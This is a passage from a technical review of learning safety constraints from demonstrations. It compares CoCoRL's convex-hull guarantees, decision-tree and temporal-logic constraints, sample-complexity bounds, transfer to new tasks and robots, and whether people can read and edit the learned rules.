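| Any convex region with flat sides (limits on weighted sums) | The triangle | Safe | Undecided |
| One or two boxes | The three points | Undecided | Undecided |

In the last row, one pair of boxes could cover the line from A to B and the single point C, while another could cover the line from A to C and the single point B. These two regions share only the three demonstrated points, so the demonstrations guarantee only that those points are safe. The same is true for a tree with unlimited boxes or a network that can represent any boundary. Either may be right to accept other points, but without that guarantee.

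Choosing the tightest fit does not solve the problem for a union of two boxes, because several fits can be equally tight. A learner that picks the line from A to B would accept $(3,1)$, which is unsafe if the true region is the line from A to C together with B. This problem does not arise for a single box or a single convex region with flat sides. Any two regions of either form that contain the demonstrations overlap in a region of the same form, so there is one smallest region that contains the demonstrations, and it lies inside the true one.

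### What the convex-hull guarantee rests on

CoCoRL assumes limits on weighted sums, so it certifies the triangle as safe. This guarantee requires that the true costs are weighted sums of the supplied features, every demonstrator stayed within the budgets, and the learner knows the demonstrators' feature expectations.

Small failures of these conditions do limited damage. If some demonstrators exceeded a budget, a policy in the hull exceeds it by at most a weighted average of their excesses, and so never by more than the worst demonstrator did. Now suppose that all the demonstrators were safe but the true cost of a step can differ from the weighted sum by up to $\eta$. For a policy in the hull with weights $\alpha_i$,

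$$J_c(\pi) \le \sum_i \alpha_i\, w^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_i) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} \le B + \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The error counts twice because it affects both the new policy and the demonstrators. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of $\eta = 0.01$ per step, the policy can exceed the budget by at most 0.2. A missing feature can make $\eta$ too large for this bound to be useful, as when speed is the only feature and both slow and fast driving are dangerous.

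Supplying extra features is safe but shrinks the set of policies the learner accepts. Lindner and colleagues note that at the intersection their method also works with all nine features instead of the four hazard indicators, but needs more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that the other five are harmless. A hull over nine features would also restrict the car's speed, heading and choice of exit to what the demonstrators had shown, so the learner would forbid going straight on if none of them had done it.

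In the extreme case of one-hot features, each demonstrator's point is an occupancy measure, and the hull contains only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. The grid experiments had 100 cells and five actions, which gives 500 features. Expected visits to each cell must equal expected arrivals, and these 100 equations leave 400 directions in which policies can differ. The hull needs at least 401 demonstrators to have any thickness in all 400 directions.

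In the grids, the hull contained only mixtures of the demonstrated policies, so CoCoRL could do no better than idealised copying. Copying had the same safety guarantee, because it could return only demonstrated policies, all of which were safe.

### How many recordings and demonstrators

In practice, the learner has to estimate feature expectations from recorded episodes. Lindner and colleagues give a number of recordings per policy that should be enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a budget by more than $\epsilon$. For $d$ features, $n$ true constraints and $k$ demonstrated policies, it is

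$$n_{\text{traj}} > \frac{d \log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

With 20 features, 3 constraints, 200 policies, $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this comes to about 94,000 recordings of each policy.

The published proof contains a slip. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, but it omits a square. If we restore the square and keep the paper's assumption that each step costs between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

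$$n_{\text{traj}} > \frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The example then needs about 47,000 recordings per policy, regardless of the number of features. But the published formula gives too few recordings when $d$ is below $1/(1-\gamma)$. With 20 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, it gives about 940,000 recordings, while the corrected one gives 4.7 million.

Someone who made four trips a day would need 32 years to produce 47,000 recordings, and would have to drive the same way throughout. The largest possible total cost in the example is 10, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 1% of the range. A tolerance of 5% would reduce the requirement to about 1,900 recordings.

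The learner can avoid the tolerance in two ways. If every recorded episode stayed within the budgets on its own, the learner can use each episode as a separate point, with nothing to estimate. Otherwise, it can keep only the policies that would be in the hull wherever the true points lie within their margins of error. This smaller region, called the guaranteed hull, is safe with high probability. But it may be empty when the margins are wide, and computing it takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

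The convex hull of the demonstrations stays inside the safe region, but it fills the region only when there is a demonstration at every corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features. A box with a lower and an upper limit on each of 20 features has $2^{20}$ corners, more than a million. A learner that knew the region was a box would need at most 40 demonstrations, one at each limit.

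Lindner and colleagues also bound the number of demonstrators needed to avoid losing reward. They assume that rewards are linear in the features, that each demonstrator is optimal, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks. If the region has $V$ corners, the probability of losing any reward on a new task is at most $\delta$ once

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/V)}{\log(1-\delta/V)}$$

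For the 20-feature box and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 350 million demonstrators. It is pessimistic because only the corners that suit somebody's goals matter. For 16 corners, as in a four-feature box, the bound is about 1,800 demonstrators, whereas CoCoRL earned high rewards at the intersection with about 200.

### Why the tree does not inherit the guarantee

The tree's safe region need not be convex, although Baert and colleagues argued that it must be. They presented the tree as building on the convexity result behind CoCoRL, and reasoned that each box is convex and that a union of convex sets is convex. But a union of convex sets can be non-convex, and only their intersection is always convex. In their navigation example, described earlier, the point halfway between two safe points can be forbidden.

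Even a convex region would not have been enough, because the result behind CoCoRL concerns a policy's expected totals, whereas the tree encloses single steps. Two hypothetical policies in the navigation example show the difference, using the boxes before pruning:

| Policy | Where it spends its steps | Steps inside the boxes | Average position | Average inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Half at $(0.2, 0.3)$, half at $(0.8, 0.9)$ | All | $(0.5, 0.6)$ | No |
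| F | Half at $(0.6, 0.5)$, half at $(1.0, 0.5)$ | None | $(0.8, 0.5)$ | Yes |

A learner that compared average positions with the boxes would reject E, which never leaves them, and accept F, which is never in them.

The method still works as an algorithm because it never makes this comparison. It checks each step separately, which gives a valid cost for a CMDP.

However, the boxes are not guaranteed to contain only safe states. For example, if demonstrators walk past a narrow pillar on both sides and the tree groups both paths into one interval, the resulting box includes the pillar. We could apply CoCoRL with "outside the boxes" as the single feature, but CoCoRL's guarantee would then hold only if the true cost were a multiple of that feature, which requires the boxes to be correct already. Support for the tree therefore has to come from its test results.

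### Learning from positive examples only

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a similar problem for formal languages, which are sets of sequences. A learner sees members of an unknown set one at a time and guesses the set after each one. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess after that. Gold proved that if the possible sets include every finite set and at least one infinite set, no learner can succeed on all of them from members alone.

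The same argument applies to a simple safety rule. Suppose a robot may enter a blue region at most $n$ times per run, for some unknown $n$, or there is no limit. Temporal logic can express each of these rules. A demonstrator first shows only runs that never enter blue, until the learner guesses a limit of zero. The demonstrator then adds runs with one entry until the learner guesses a limit of one, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it is wrong when that limit is the true one. If it makes them all, it changes its answer forever and never settles on "no limit", although that rule fits every run shown. One run labelled as having too many entries would rule out "no limit".

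Gold's theorem concerns learning the exact rule from examples given in the least helpful order, so it doesn't rule out learning something useful. It also doesn't apply if the designer limits the length of the formula, because a fixed list of events then gives only finitely many rules. But the learner still needs a way to choose among them.

Preferring the shortest formula is not enough, because the shortest formula that fits any set of positive examples is "true", which allows every run. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) points out this problem and describes a remedy, which is to set a maximum length and look for a most specific formula, one that no other fitting formula within the limit implies. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) combines preferences for short and restrictive descriptions in this way to learn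 both temporal formulas and finite automata. *ILCL* instead avoids "true" by scoring a formula by how many of the learner's own runs it forbids.

The maximum formula length largely determines how far the learner generalises. If the limit is high, the most specific formula can list the demonstrated runs one by one and forbid everything else, much as a very deep decision tree can have a tiny box around each data point.

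If the limit on formula length is strict, there may be several most specific formulas. Suppose every demonstrator avoids red and reaches green, and a formula may contain only one operator and one comparison. "Always avoid red" and "eventually reach green" both fit, and neither implies the other. If the learner picks the second and the first is the true rule, the robot may drive through red. Requiring both would be safe, but the combined formula exceeds the limit. The same problem arises with two boxes, where the overlap of two possible answers is not itself a possible answer.

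### The difficulty of finding a short rule

Examples of bad behaviour rule out the formula "true", but a computational problem remains. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any formula up to a given length is true of all the good runs and false of all the bad ones.

Simpler formulas do not remove the difficulty. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, studied formulas without "until". When the only operators are "next" and "and", an efficient algorithm can find a formula at most three times as long as the shortest one. But unless P = NP, no family of efficient algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the shortest length. This helps explain why *ILCL* uses a genetic algorithm, which may find a good formula but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

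Learning theorists proved similar results for the other forms in the 1980s. It is NP-hard to decide whether a DNF formula with just two clauses can separate labelled safe and unsafe examples. It is also NP-hard to decide whether two half-spaces can separate them, with every safe point in both half-spaces and every unsafe point outside at least one.

CoCoRL avoids this problem because it uses only safe points and keeps every face of their convex hull. The number of faces can be very large when there are many features. Safety Polytope, the method for language models, has to separate safe texts from unsafe ones with a fixed number of flat boundaries. It trains these boundaries by gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find the best ones.

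### Evidence from better-paid alternatives

On their five-by-five grid with a U-shaped hazard, Chou and colleagues measured how much it helps to know which better-paid alternatives the demonstrators passed up. The table gives the number of unsafe sets that remained possible, out of about 34 million at the start:

| Demonstrations | Using the safe paths only | Adding the shorter paths they avoided |
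|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not distinguish between the last three, because they differ in two doubtful cells and no task has a shorter path that passes through only one of those cells.

An alternative path is most informative when it differs from a demonstration in only one cell. Such a path can rule out half of the unsafe sets that are still possible, whereas one that passes through five cells of unknown status may rule out only one in 32. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstrated path fixed and vary a short piece of it.

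They also prove that when a robot moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ in one step, the method can establish that a point is unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the hazard's edge. Any path that goes deeper also passes through other unsafe points, and the learner can't tell which of them made the path unsafe. With steps of half a metre and a pit four metres wide, the method can prove at most the outer half-metre unsafe.

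Knowing that the outer ring of a pit is unsafe may be enough for planning, because the robot can't reach the middle without first landing in the ring. But the demonstrations can leave gaps in the ring. When the reward favours short paths, a demonstrator who walks straight along the edge of a pit provides no evidence about it, because the straight path would be the shortest even if the pit weren't there. Assuming that the constraint has a particular form can fill such gaps. For example, if the hazard is a single box, every point between two unsafe points is also unsafe.

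These inferences become less reliable when the demonstrator is less skilled. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues recorded people steering around an obstacle. They treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost (what the driver was trying to minimise) was less than 90% of the demonstration's. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

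Lindner and colleagues show that CoCoRL can also identify some unsafe policies if each demonstrator maximised a reward that is linear in the same features as the costs. In the example with three drivers, A was at $(1,1)$, and B and C did more tailgating or more speeding. If A was free to drive like B or C, A's reward cannot increase with either feature, and it must decrease with at least one unless A was indifferent between all three drivers' behaviour. A would then have preferred $(0,0)$, so the learner concludes that $(0,0)$ is unsafe.

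That conclusion is wrong, since a car at $(0,0)$ is never too close and never too fast. The mistake comes from the assumption about A's reward, which surely included reaching a destination as well as the two listed features. Proving that a policy is dangerous takes stronger assumptions than proving that it is safe, and even with these assumptions, $(4,4)$ remains undecided.

When the reward is unknown, it may be impossible to distinguish a rule from a preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite problem, in which the constraints are known and the learner infers the reward. They consider agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, of a kind that makes the best policy unique. Under mild conditions, an agent with reward $r$ and constraints on the costs $c_j$ then behaves exactly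 like an unconstrained agent with the reward

$$r - \sum_j \xi_j c_j$$

for some multipliers $\xi_j \ge 0$. Recordings of a single task therefore can't reveal whether a driver keeps away from lorries because of a rule or because of a dislike of lorries. (Without the bonus, several policies may be equally good and the equivalence can fail, as it did for the delivery robot with two streets.) CoCoRL doesn't need to settle the question, because the driver was safe either way. A method that infers prohibitions does need to.

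### Unsafe examples and human labels

An unsafe example is more informative when the form is restrictive. Suppose a policy at $(7,1)$ is found to be unsafe. If the costs are linear, any point between two safe points is also safe, so $(9,1)$ must be unsafe because $(7,1)$ lies halfway between it and driver B at $(5,1)$. If the safe region can be any union of boxes, we learn only that $(7,1)$ itself is unsafe.

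But unsafe examples cannot enlarge the region that CoCoRL certifies as safe. They all lie outside the triangle, so the triangle might still be the whole safe region. To certify $(4,4)$, the learner needs either another safe demonstration or a stronger assumption, such as a limit on the number of constraints.

Unsafe examples, including simulated ones like those of Zhang and colleagues, are more useful for trees, formulas and networks, because learning these forms involves guessing where the boundary lies. But Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that neither unsafe data nor the right form ensures a correct answer. They gave ICSDICE, the earlier method that learns partly from possibly unsafe behaviour, the right form of constraint, a lower limit on position. The true limit was −3 for both robots, but ICSDICE learned −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for Ant. Their own method's error on Ant,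 described earlier, was about the same size but made the limit too strict. Only the limit of −3.99 would let the robot into the forbidden area.

People can also label the agent's own behaviour. With enough labels, the method of Chirra and colleagues in theory errs only on the side of caution, as CoCoRL does. On seven of 11 simulated tasks, it earned about 80% or more of the reward of the best agent trained with the true cost. On one task, its average cost was 41.25, above the budget of 40, but the agent trained with the true cost also exceeded the budget.

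A program with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the method works when people make labeling mistakes. Some tasks also required a label for every step. In the driving tasks, the untrained agent was so unsafe that nearly every longer segment would have contained a violation, and labels for whole segments would have been useless for telling safe steps from unsafe ones.

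To reduce labeling, the program requests labels only for runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. In a comparison, this took about 1,950 queries and worked better than choosing 2,000 runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. Chirra and colleagues also tried raising the budget to compensate for safe steps that the classifier had marked as unsafe. This improved performance, but the safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

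The policies most worth asking an evaluator about are those that CoCoRL can neither certify as safe nor rule out, and Lindner and colleagues suggest them as a starting point for an interactive version of the method. If an evaluator confirmed that the policy at $(4,4)$ was safe, that point would become a fourth corner of the hull, and CoCoRL could then also certify $(3,3)$, which is outside the triangle. But the evaluator would have to judge the policy's average over many runs, because one safe run does not show that a policy stays within its budgets.

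## Whether a learned constraint carries over to new tasks, agents and surroundings

A learned constraint is most useful in situations the demonstrators never faced. For the same task in the same environment, an agent could copy the demonstrators instead, which worked as well as CoCoRL in the grid environments of Lindner and colleagues. The practical test is therefore whether the constraint still keeps an agent safe and lets it do its job after the task, agent or surroundings change.

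A new reward changes the task, as when the same car is given a new destination. New dynamics change the effects of actions, as when a road ices over or surrounding traffic becomes more aggressive. A new agent, such as a robot with different wheels, usually brings new dynamics too. It may also change what a measurement means, since the same speed can be routine for one robot and reckless for another.

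### Linear costs with new goals and new traffic

Lindner and colleagues first moved the goal cells in their grids. CoCoRL and copying the demonstrated policies gave identical results, and both stayed safe. The two methods differed only when the dynamics changed. For that test, they collected demonstrations in grids where 20% of the agent's moves were random, then used the learned constraints in grids where every move went as intended. CoCoRL still returned safe policies, but the copied policies broke the limits.

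Removing noise can make a safe policy unsafe. Suppose a demonstrator next to a restricted cell always tries to enter it. If the random moves are spread evenly over the five actions, the attempt succeeds 84% of the time, which may be just within the budget. Without noise, it always succeeds, which may exceed the budget. CoCoRL avoids this problem because it searches for a new policy and counts that policy's visits in the new grid.

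The proof behind CoCoRL covers this case. Write $\mathbf{f}'(\pi)$ for a policy's feature expectations in the new surroundings. If they lie in the hull of the old demonstrations, then for every true cost $j$

$$w_j^\top \mathbf{f}'(\pi) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, w_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_i) \le B_j$$

This argument does not depend on the dynamics, so the guarantee holds however they change, as long as the true weights and budgets stay the same.

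However, there may be no policy inside the hull in the new surroundings. In the example with three drivers, the hull contained only policies that sometimes drive too close ($x_1 \ge 1$). On an empty road $x_1$ is 0 whatever the agent does, so no policy satisfies the constraints unless the designer has dropped the lower limits.

At the simulated intersection, the demonstrators only turned left or right, but the new task rewarded going straight. CoCoRL produced safe policies that earned good rewards, while copying the demonstrators did much worse because none of them had gone straight. CoCoRL succeeded partly because the researchers chose features that left out the exits.

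In another test, the other drivers kept large distances during the demonstrations and small ones afterwards. Unlike copying, CoCoRL stayed safe, although its safe results again include some cases where the program fell back on standing still. The penalties from inverse reinforcement learning caused many more violations when the reward changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the size of the penalty, learned alongside the old rewards, was no longer right.

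### Rules moved between robots and tasks

Baert and colleagues hoped that rules learned once would serve other robots and other tasks. To test this, they learned rules from each of their four combinations of robot and task, then trained new agents on all four. The robots had to avoid hazards in every combination, so ideal rules would have worked equally well everywhere. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average true cost:

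| Rules learned from | Point, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Goal | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

Learned constraints carried over better to a new robot than to a new task, but the results were uneven. On the Goal task, the Point robot kept 88% of its usual reward under the Car robot's constraint, but its cost rose by nearly half. Car's cost barely changed under Point's constraint, but it lost two thirds of its reward. On the Push task, swapping constraints between the two robots had little effect, though rewards were already so low that they had little room to fall.

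Rules learned on Goal were too lenient for Push and roughly doubled the cost for both robots. Rules learned on Push were too strict for Goal, where they cut the cost to 4.5 for Point and 14.4 for Car. The robots also earned almost no reward there, so the low costs are not evidence of skilful avoidance.

A likely reason is that the tree also captures the expert's habits, which depend on the task. For example, the rules learned from the Point agent on the Goal task forbid a velocity above 1.46 in one direction and an acceleration below −5.42. Baert and colleagues planned to study how the tree's depth affects transfer.

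### Temporal formulas in new places

*ILCL* describes larger changes to the surroundings. For each new environment, Cho and colleagues trained a new policy under the formula they had already learned:

| Task | During learning | During testing |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Coloured regions, 25 steps | New number, size and placement of regions, an area 1.5 times larger, 50 steps |
| Wiping | One surface | Wavy surfaces of several frequencies |
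| Peg insertion | Holes tilted by up to 10° | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° either way |

ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. The five alternative methods broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on wiping, which did better largely because the roller often got stuck at the start and earned little reward.

On peg insertion, however, ILCL itself broke the true constraint in 63.3% of runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict measure, since the violations were slight on average. They also point to the adjustable penalty used in training, which can let an agent violate the constraint to gain reward in an unfamiliar setting.

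A separate check supports the second reason. Of the peg runs that satisfied the learned formula, 11.2% broke the true one. That figure comes from one example formula, whereas 63.3% is an average over five, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the learned formula carried over much better than the agent's compliance with it.

Cho and colleagues also tried peg insertion on a real robot arm, with holes tilted by 90°, 60° and −25°. The arm succeeded at all three angles after about four hours of training on each, but they report no failure rate.

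The choice of measurements also helped. The peg's tilt was measured relative to the hole, so a threshold on it means the same thing at any hole angle. Distances to the nearest coloured region make sense on any map. But the alternative methods had the same measurements, so these alone cannot explain ILCL's lead.

These results do not rank the three forms of constraint, because no published study appears to have tested linear costs, trees and temporal formulas on the same tasks. Baert and colleagues did not run CoCoRL, and Cho and colleagues cite the tree method but did not run it. The measures also differ: limits on average totals at the intersection, average cost for the trees, and the share of runs with any violation for the formulas. CoCoRL's lack of violations and ILCL's 63.3% could reflect the difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the measures as much as the form of the constraint.

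### A constraint or a corrected reward

Hugessen and colleagues found that a learner that has the reward can include the constraint in it as a correction and do just as well on the original task. Yue and colleagues studied what happens when the task then changes.

They work through an example like the earlier one with two routes, but on a grid with two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal at the top left is worth 10, and a forbidden cell lies between them. With a discount factor of 0.7, a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell is enough to explain the expert's detour, because just below that cell, going up is worth $-3 + 0.7 \times 7 = 1.9$ and stepping aside is worth $0.7 \times 3.43 = 2.4$.

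In the new setting, the goal is worth 20 and moves from some cells are less reliable. Going up is now worth $-3 + 0.7 \times 14 = 6.8$ and stepping aside about 4.0, so the agent drives through the forbidden cell. The higher reward alone would have caused this, since stepping aside would be worth only 4.8 even if moves were as reliable as before.

A learned cost with a budget of zero does not have this weakness, because no amount of reward can offset a violation. Yue and colleagues prove this for the state-action pairs that would bring more reward than the expert's choice in both the old and new settings. The expert must therefore have avoided these pairs for safety, and every cost that explains the original demonstrations also forbids them in the new setting.

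The lemma does not cover hazards outside the overlap. If a dangerous cell is in a corner where the expert had no reward to gain, the demonstrations may not show that the cell is dangerous, and an agent given a new goal in that corner would go straight there.

In four grid experiments, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the share of random moves from 5% to 10%. The corrected rewards produced unsafe policies in all four new settings, while the learned costs produced safe policies that earned about as much as the expert. A fixed correction is at a disadvantage in these tests because it doesn't grow with the reward. If the designer had known the new scale, multiplying the correction by the same factor would have offset that part of the change. Constrained training makes a similar adjustment automatically when it raises the multiplier on the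 cost.

With a budget above zero, a learned cost can fail too. Suppose entering a cell truly costs 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring discounting. A learned cost of 0.85 is also over the budget, so it explains equally well why a deterministic expert stays out. If the move into the cell later succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected cost is 0.9 under the true cost, which is still over the budget, but 0.765 under the learned cost, which is within it. CoCoRL would avoid this error if visits to the cell were a feature, because if no demonstrator entered the cell, every point in the hull of their demonstrations would have zero visits.

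A learned cost does not depend on the size of the new reward, even with a positive budget. In one such test, the correction became unsafe once the goal's reward rose from 1 to 1.6, while the learned cost stayed safe up to 2, the highest value tried.

A transferred cost can also forbid too much. For a zero budget, Yue and colleagues bound the loss from using the learned cost instead of the true one by

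$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_1^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max},\; \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}\Big\}$$

Here $d_1$ measures the error in the learned cost, $\theta_{\max}$ is an angle that grows as the old and new dynamics diverge, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss under the new reward with the old dynamics. The bound assumes that the true constraint is unchanged and that agents explore every permitted state.

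The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ make the bound useless as a numerical guarantee. For a grid of 49 cells with four moves and $\gamma = 0.9$, their published formulas make $\varepsilon$ more than 100 billion times $\varepsilon_1$. The bound still shows that the accuracy of the cost and the similarity of the dynamics are what matter.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

A learned constraint can depend on the demonstrators' dynamics. Suppose that cars must not hit a wall and that the demonstrators' brakes slow them by 8 m/s². A car heading for the wall at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop, so a safe driver is never 15 metres away at that speed. Safe demonstrations therefore contain neither crashes nor states where a crash has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided, and a learner may forbid both.

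Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove a general version of this. In control engineering, the failure set contains the states where failure has happened, and the backward reachable tube also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable. Forbidding either one gives the same best policies, because any policy that enters the tube ends in failure. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two the expert meant to avoid.

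They then analyse an idealised round of the game that Kim and colleagues use, in which a classifier compares the states that the learner and the expert visit. If $\rho$ is how often each visits a state, the best classifier gives the state a score of

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

An unconstrained learner that acts partly at random visits every state at least occasionally. If the expert also visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the score is infinite on the tube and nowhere else. The proof assumes this full coverage and a perfect solver. Demonstrations of many tasks make the coverage assumption more realistic.

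Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version of the car could steer and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. With roughly 200 demonstrations of each version, the learned region was larger for the less agile car, and both regions resembled the tubes computed by a numerical solver. For a very agile car, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier experiments with agile robots seemed to recover the failure set.

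Qadri and colleagues analysed transfer between the cars but did not test it experimentally. In the braking example, the constraint from a car with weak brakes (4 m/s²) would make a car with strong brakes keep 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, although 25 would be enough. Transfer in the opposite direction would not cause excess caution, because the car with weak brakes already has to stay out of its own, larger tube, which contains the smaller one. Qadri and colleagues write that moving a constraint from a moderately agile car to a less agile one would also cause excess caution, but for the same reason it would not.

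All of this assumes that the new agent trains in its own dynamics and never breaks the constraint. Only checking whether the present state satisfies the constraint is riskier. The constraint for strong brakes is $v^2 \le 16d$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres. A car at 20 m/s and 30 metres away passes this check, but with weak brakes it needs 50 metres to stop. An agent trained with the weak brakes would learn to slow down earlier, because even full braking from this state breaks the constraint 10 metres later.

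Whether a learned constraint carries over matters for safety filters, which correct a controller's actions while it operates. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a filter on the labels. The filter changes the planned action only as much as needed to keep the system inside the safe region. It outperformed two earlier methods across four simulated systems. The method requires known dynamics, and the filter becomes too cautious if the expert departs from the planned actions for reasons other than safety.

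The results for Point and Car do not follow this theory. Car is harder to steer, so its rules should have been too strict for Point, and Point's rules should not have reduced Car's reward. Instead, Point's cost rose under Car's rules, and Car lost most of its reward under Point's. The experiment was far from meeting the theory's conditions, since the demonstrations contained violations and the tree used no information about the reward. Differences in agility explain only part of what goes wrong when a constraint learned from one robot is applied to another.

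Errors in a learned dynamics model can also distort a constraint. If the model used in Counterfactual KKT wrongly predicts how actions change the state, the learner may adjust the constraint to compensate. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse how sensitive the recovered limits are to such errors when the constraint's form is known.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints over features that do not depend on the dynamics. For the cars, one candidate is the distance to the wall divided by the car's stopping distance. A minimum ratio of 1 works for any brakes, but calculating the ratio requires knowing how good the brakes are. They also suggest learning a constraint under several different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. With cars that differ only in their brakes, this gives the tube of the car with the strongest brakes, so learning from the other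 cars adds nothing. This approach would help more with vehicles that have different strengths, such as one that turns sharply and another that stops quickly, because each can escape some states that the other cannot.

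## Whether people can read and correct a learned constraint

Baert and colleagues consider readability a main advantage of their decision tree over CoCoRL. They published the pruned constraint that they learned from the highD motorway recordings, so anyone can test this claim by reading it. It starts with eight plain limits:

| Measurement | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | 20.67 to 47.47 |
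| Sideways speed | −0.95 to 0.96 |
| Gap to the car ahead in the same lane | At least 18.83 |
| Gap to the car behind in the same lane | At least 18.83 |
| Distance to the left edge of the road | At least 4.42 |
| Distance to the right edge of the road | At least 2.02 |

A driver can judge these limits and would soon notice two problems. A car breaks the minimum speed limit when it slows down for a traffic jam, and it breaks the minimum gap behind it when another driver tailgates it.

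Several long clauses follow. The last one counts a step as a violation when all of these conditions hold:

- the car is driving roughly straight ahead;
- it is in the right-hand lane, between 2.02 and 4.65 from the edge of the road;
- the nearest car behind it in its own lane is at least 219.6 away;
- the nearest car behind it in the lane to its left is at least 325.83 away;
- the nearest car ahead in the lane to its left is more than 344.91 away.

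Under this clause, the car must not stay in the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is clear. Baert and colleagues say it pushes the car one lane to the left and call it debatable whether that is desirable. German drivers are generally supposed to keep right. If the distance sensor reads its maximum of 500 when there is no other car, a car alone on the motorway breaks the clause whenever it drives straight ahead in the right-hand lane.

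People found this fault by reading the clause. The driving tests could not have revealed it, because they measured collisions and departures from the road. Pruning kept the clause because the agent broke it often enough during training. The clause takes some care to read, since the paper's explanation uses the same symbol for the car ahead and the car behind.

Calling a learned constraint "interpretable" can mean that people can find an error in it, correct the error, or prove that the constraint has some property. A constraint may allow one of these without the others.

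### Editing a rule

Deleting the debatable clause is easy. The formula is an "or" of clauses, so deleting one permits only the steps that no other clause forbids. Deleting one face of a convex hull can loosen the constraint much more. In the earlier example with three drivers, removing the limit $3x_1 + 4x_2 \le 19$ would allow any amount of tailgating and speeding.

Changing a number in the tree's formula is harder than deleting a clause, because the designer has to find and change every clause that repeats the number. Suppose a designer wants to penalise the car less readily for being tailgated, and lowers the minimum gap behind it from 18.83 to 10. Another clause, which applies one lane further left, forbids driving there when a car in the next lane to the left is less than 236.11 behind, but only if the follower in the car's own lane is between 18.83 and 328.76 behind. If that follower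 is now at 15, the edited formula no longer restricts the gap to the car in the next lane.

A short formula is manageable, but an unpruned one can be very long. Every branching point in the tree adds at least two clauses, one for values below its lowest interval and one for values above its highest. If every branching point produces two intervals, a tree of depth 6 has 63 branching points and at least 126 clauses. A tree of depth 10, the deepest that Baert and colleagues compared, has 1,023 branching points and at least 2,046 clauses, each with up to 19 comparisons. At one minute per clause, reading the whole formula would take at least 34 hours.

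Pruning shortens the formula, but a clause it wrongly removes is harder for a reader to notice than an odd clause that remains.

### Tests of whether people understand specifications

Researchers often call logical rules interpretable without testing whether people can interpret them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable. None of these papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

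They then tested 62 people, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Participants saw a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer "yes", "no, because some plans lose" or "no, because no plan can satisfy it". Each participant judged 30 cases and was paid for every correct answer.

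Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

Participants were usually right when a specification was valid, but when it allowed the player to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, although participants with greater familiarity tended to score somewhat higher.

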